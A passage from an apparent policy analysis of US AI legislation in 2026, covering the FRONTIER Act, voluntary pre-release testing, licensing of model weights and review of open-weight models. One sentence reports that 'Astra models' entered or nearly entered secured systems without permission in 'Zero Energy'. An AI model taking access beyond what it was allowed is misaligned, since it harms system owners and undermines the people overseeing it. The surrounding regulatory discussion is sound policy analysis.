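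The FRONTIER Act comes closest to providing a legal basis for what Commerce did in June. Under it, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order would also apply to American users, whom the June letter did not cover. That is a high standard, and it would have been hard to meet with the evidence the government has described about Fable.

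Sanders and Casar's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to enter secured systems without permission. The Astra models did something very similar in Zero Energy, so a definition meant for future systems may already partly describe current ones.

Free speech is an obstacle for any law that licenses weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. An essay in Lawfare objects to the purpose of such laws, calling it a fallacy that the United States stays ahead by denying its best models to rivals. That objection is stronger against a control meant to preserve a commercial lead than against one meant to keep an unfiltered hacking tool from a criminal group.

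Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Sponsors of unfinished bills will then have to reintroduce them, and President Trump can veto any that pass. Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest in several of these areas but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

#### Voluntary testing

Of these designs, only President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 is in operation at the federal level. It lets developers choose to give the government early access to a model. Testing of this kind could have given officials their own evidence about Fable's filters before the public had access.

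Its weakness is that a bad result has no set consequence. The government can ask a developer to hold back, as it did with GPT-5.6, or send another letter like the one in June. A company that cooperates might supply the evidence for a restriction, while one that stays away gives the government less to act on. Commerce could reduce that problem by publishing in advance what results would lead it to intervene, but it has not.

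Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* proposes extending the government's risk review to open models. It opposes banning them but argues that their developers should also have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. For American developers, the review could work much as it does for closed models, with testing done before publication. Chinese developers have little reason to submit to it, and CAISI has no power to delay the release of the Chinese models it evaluates.
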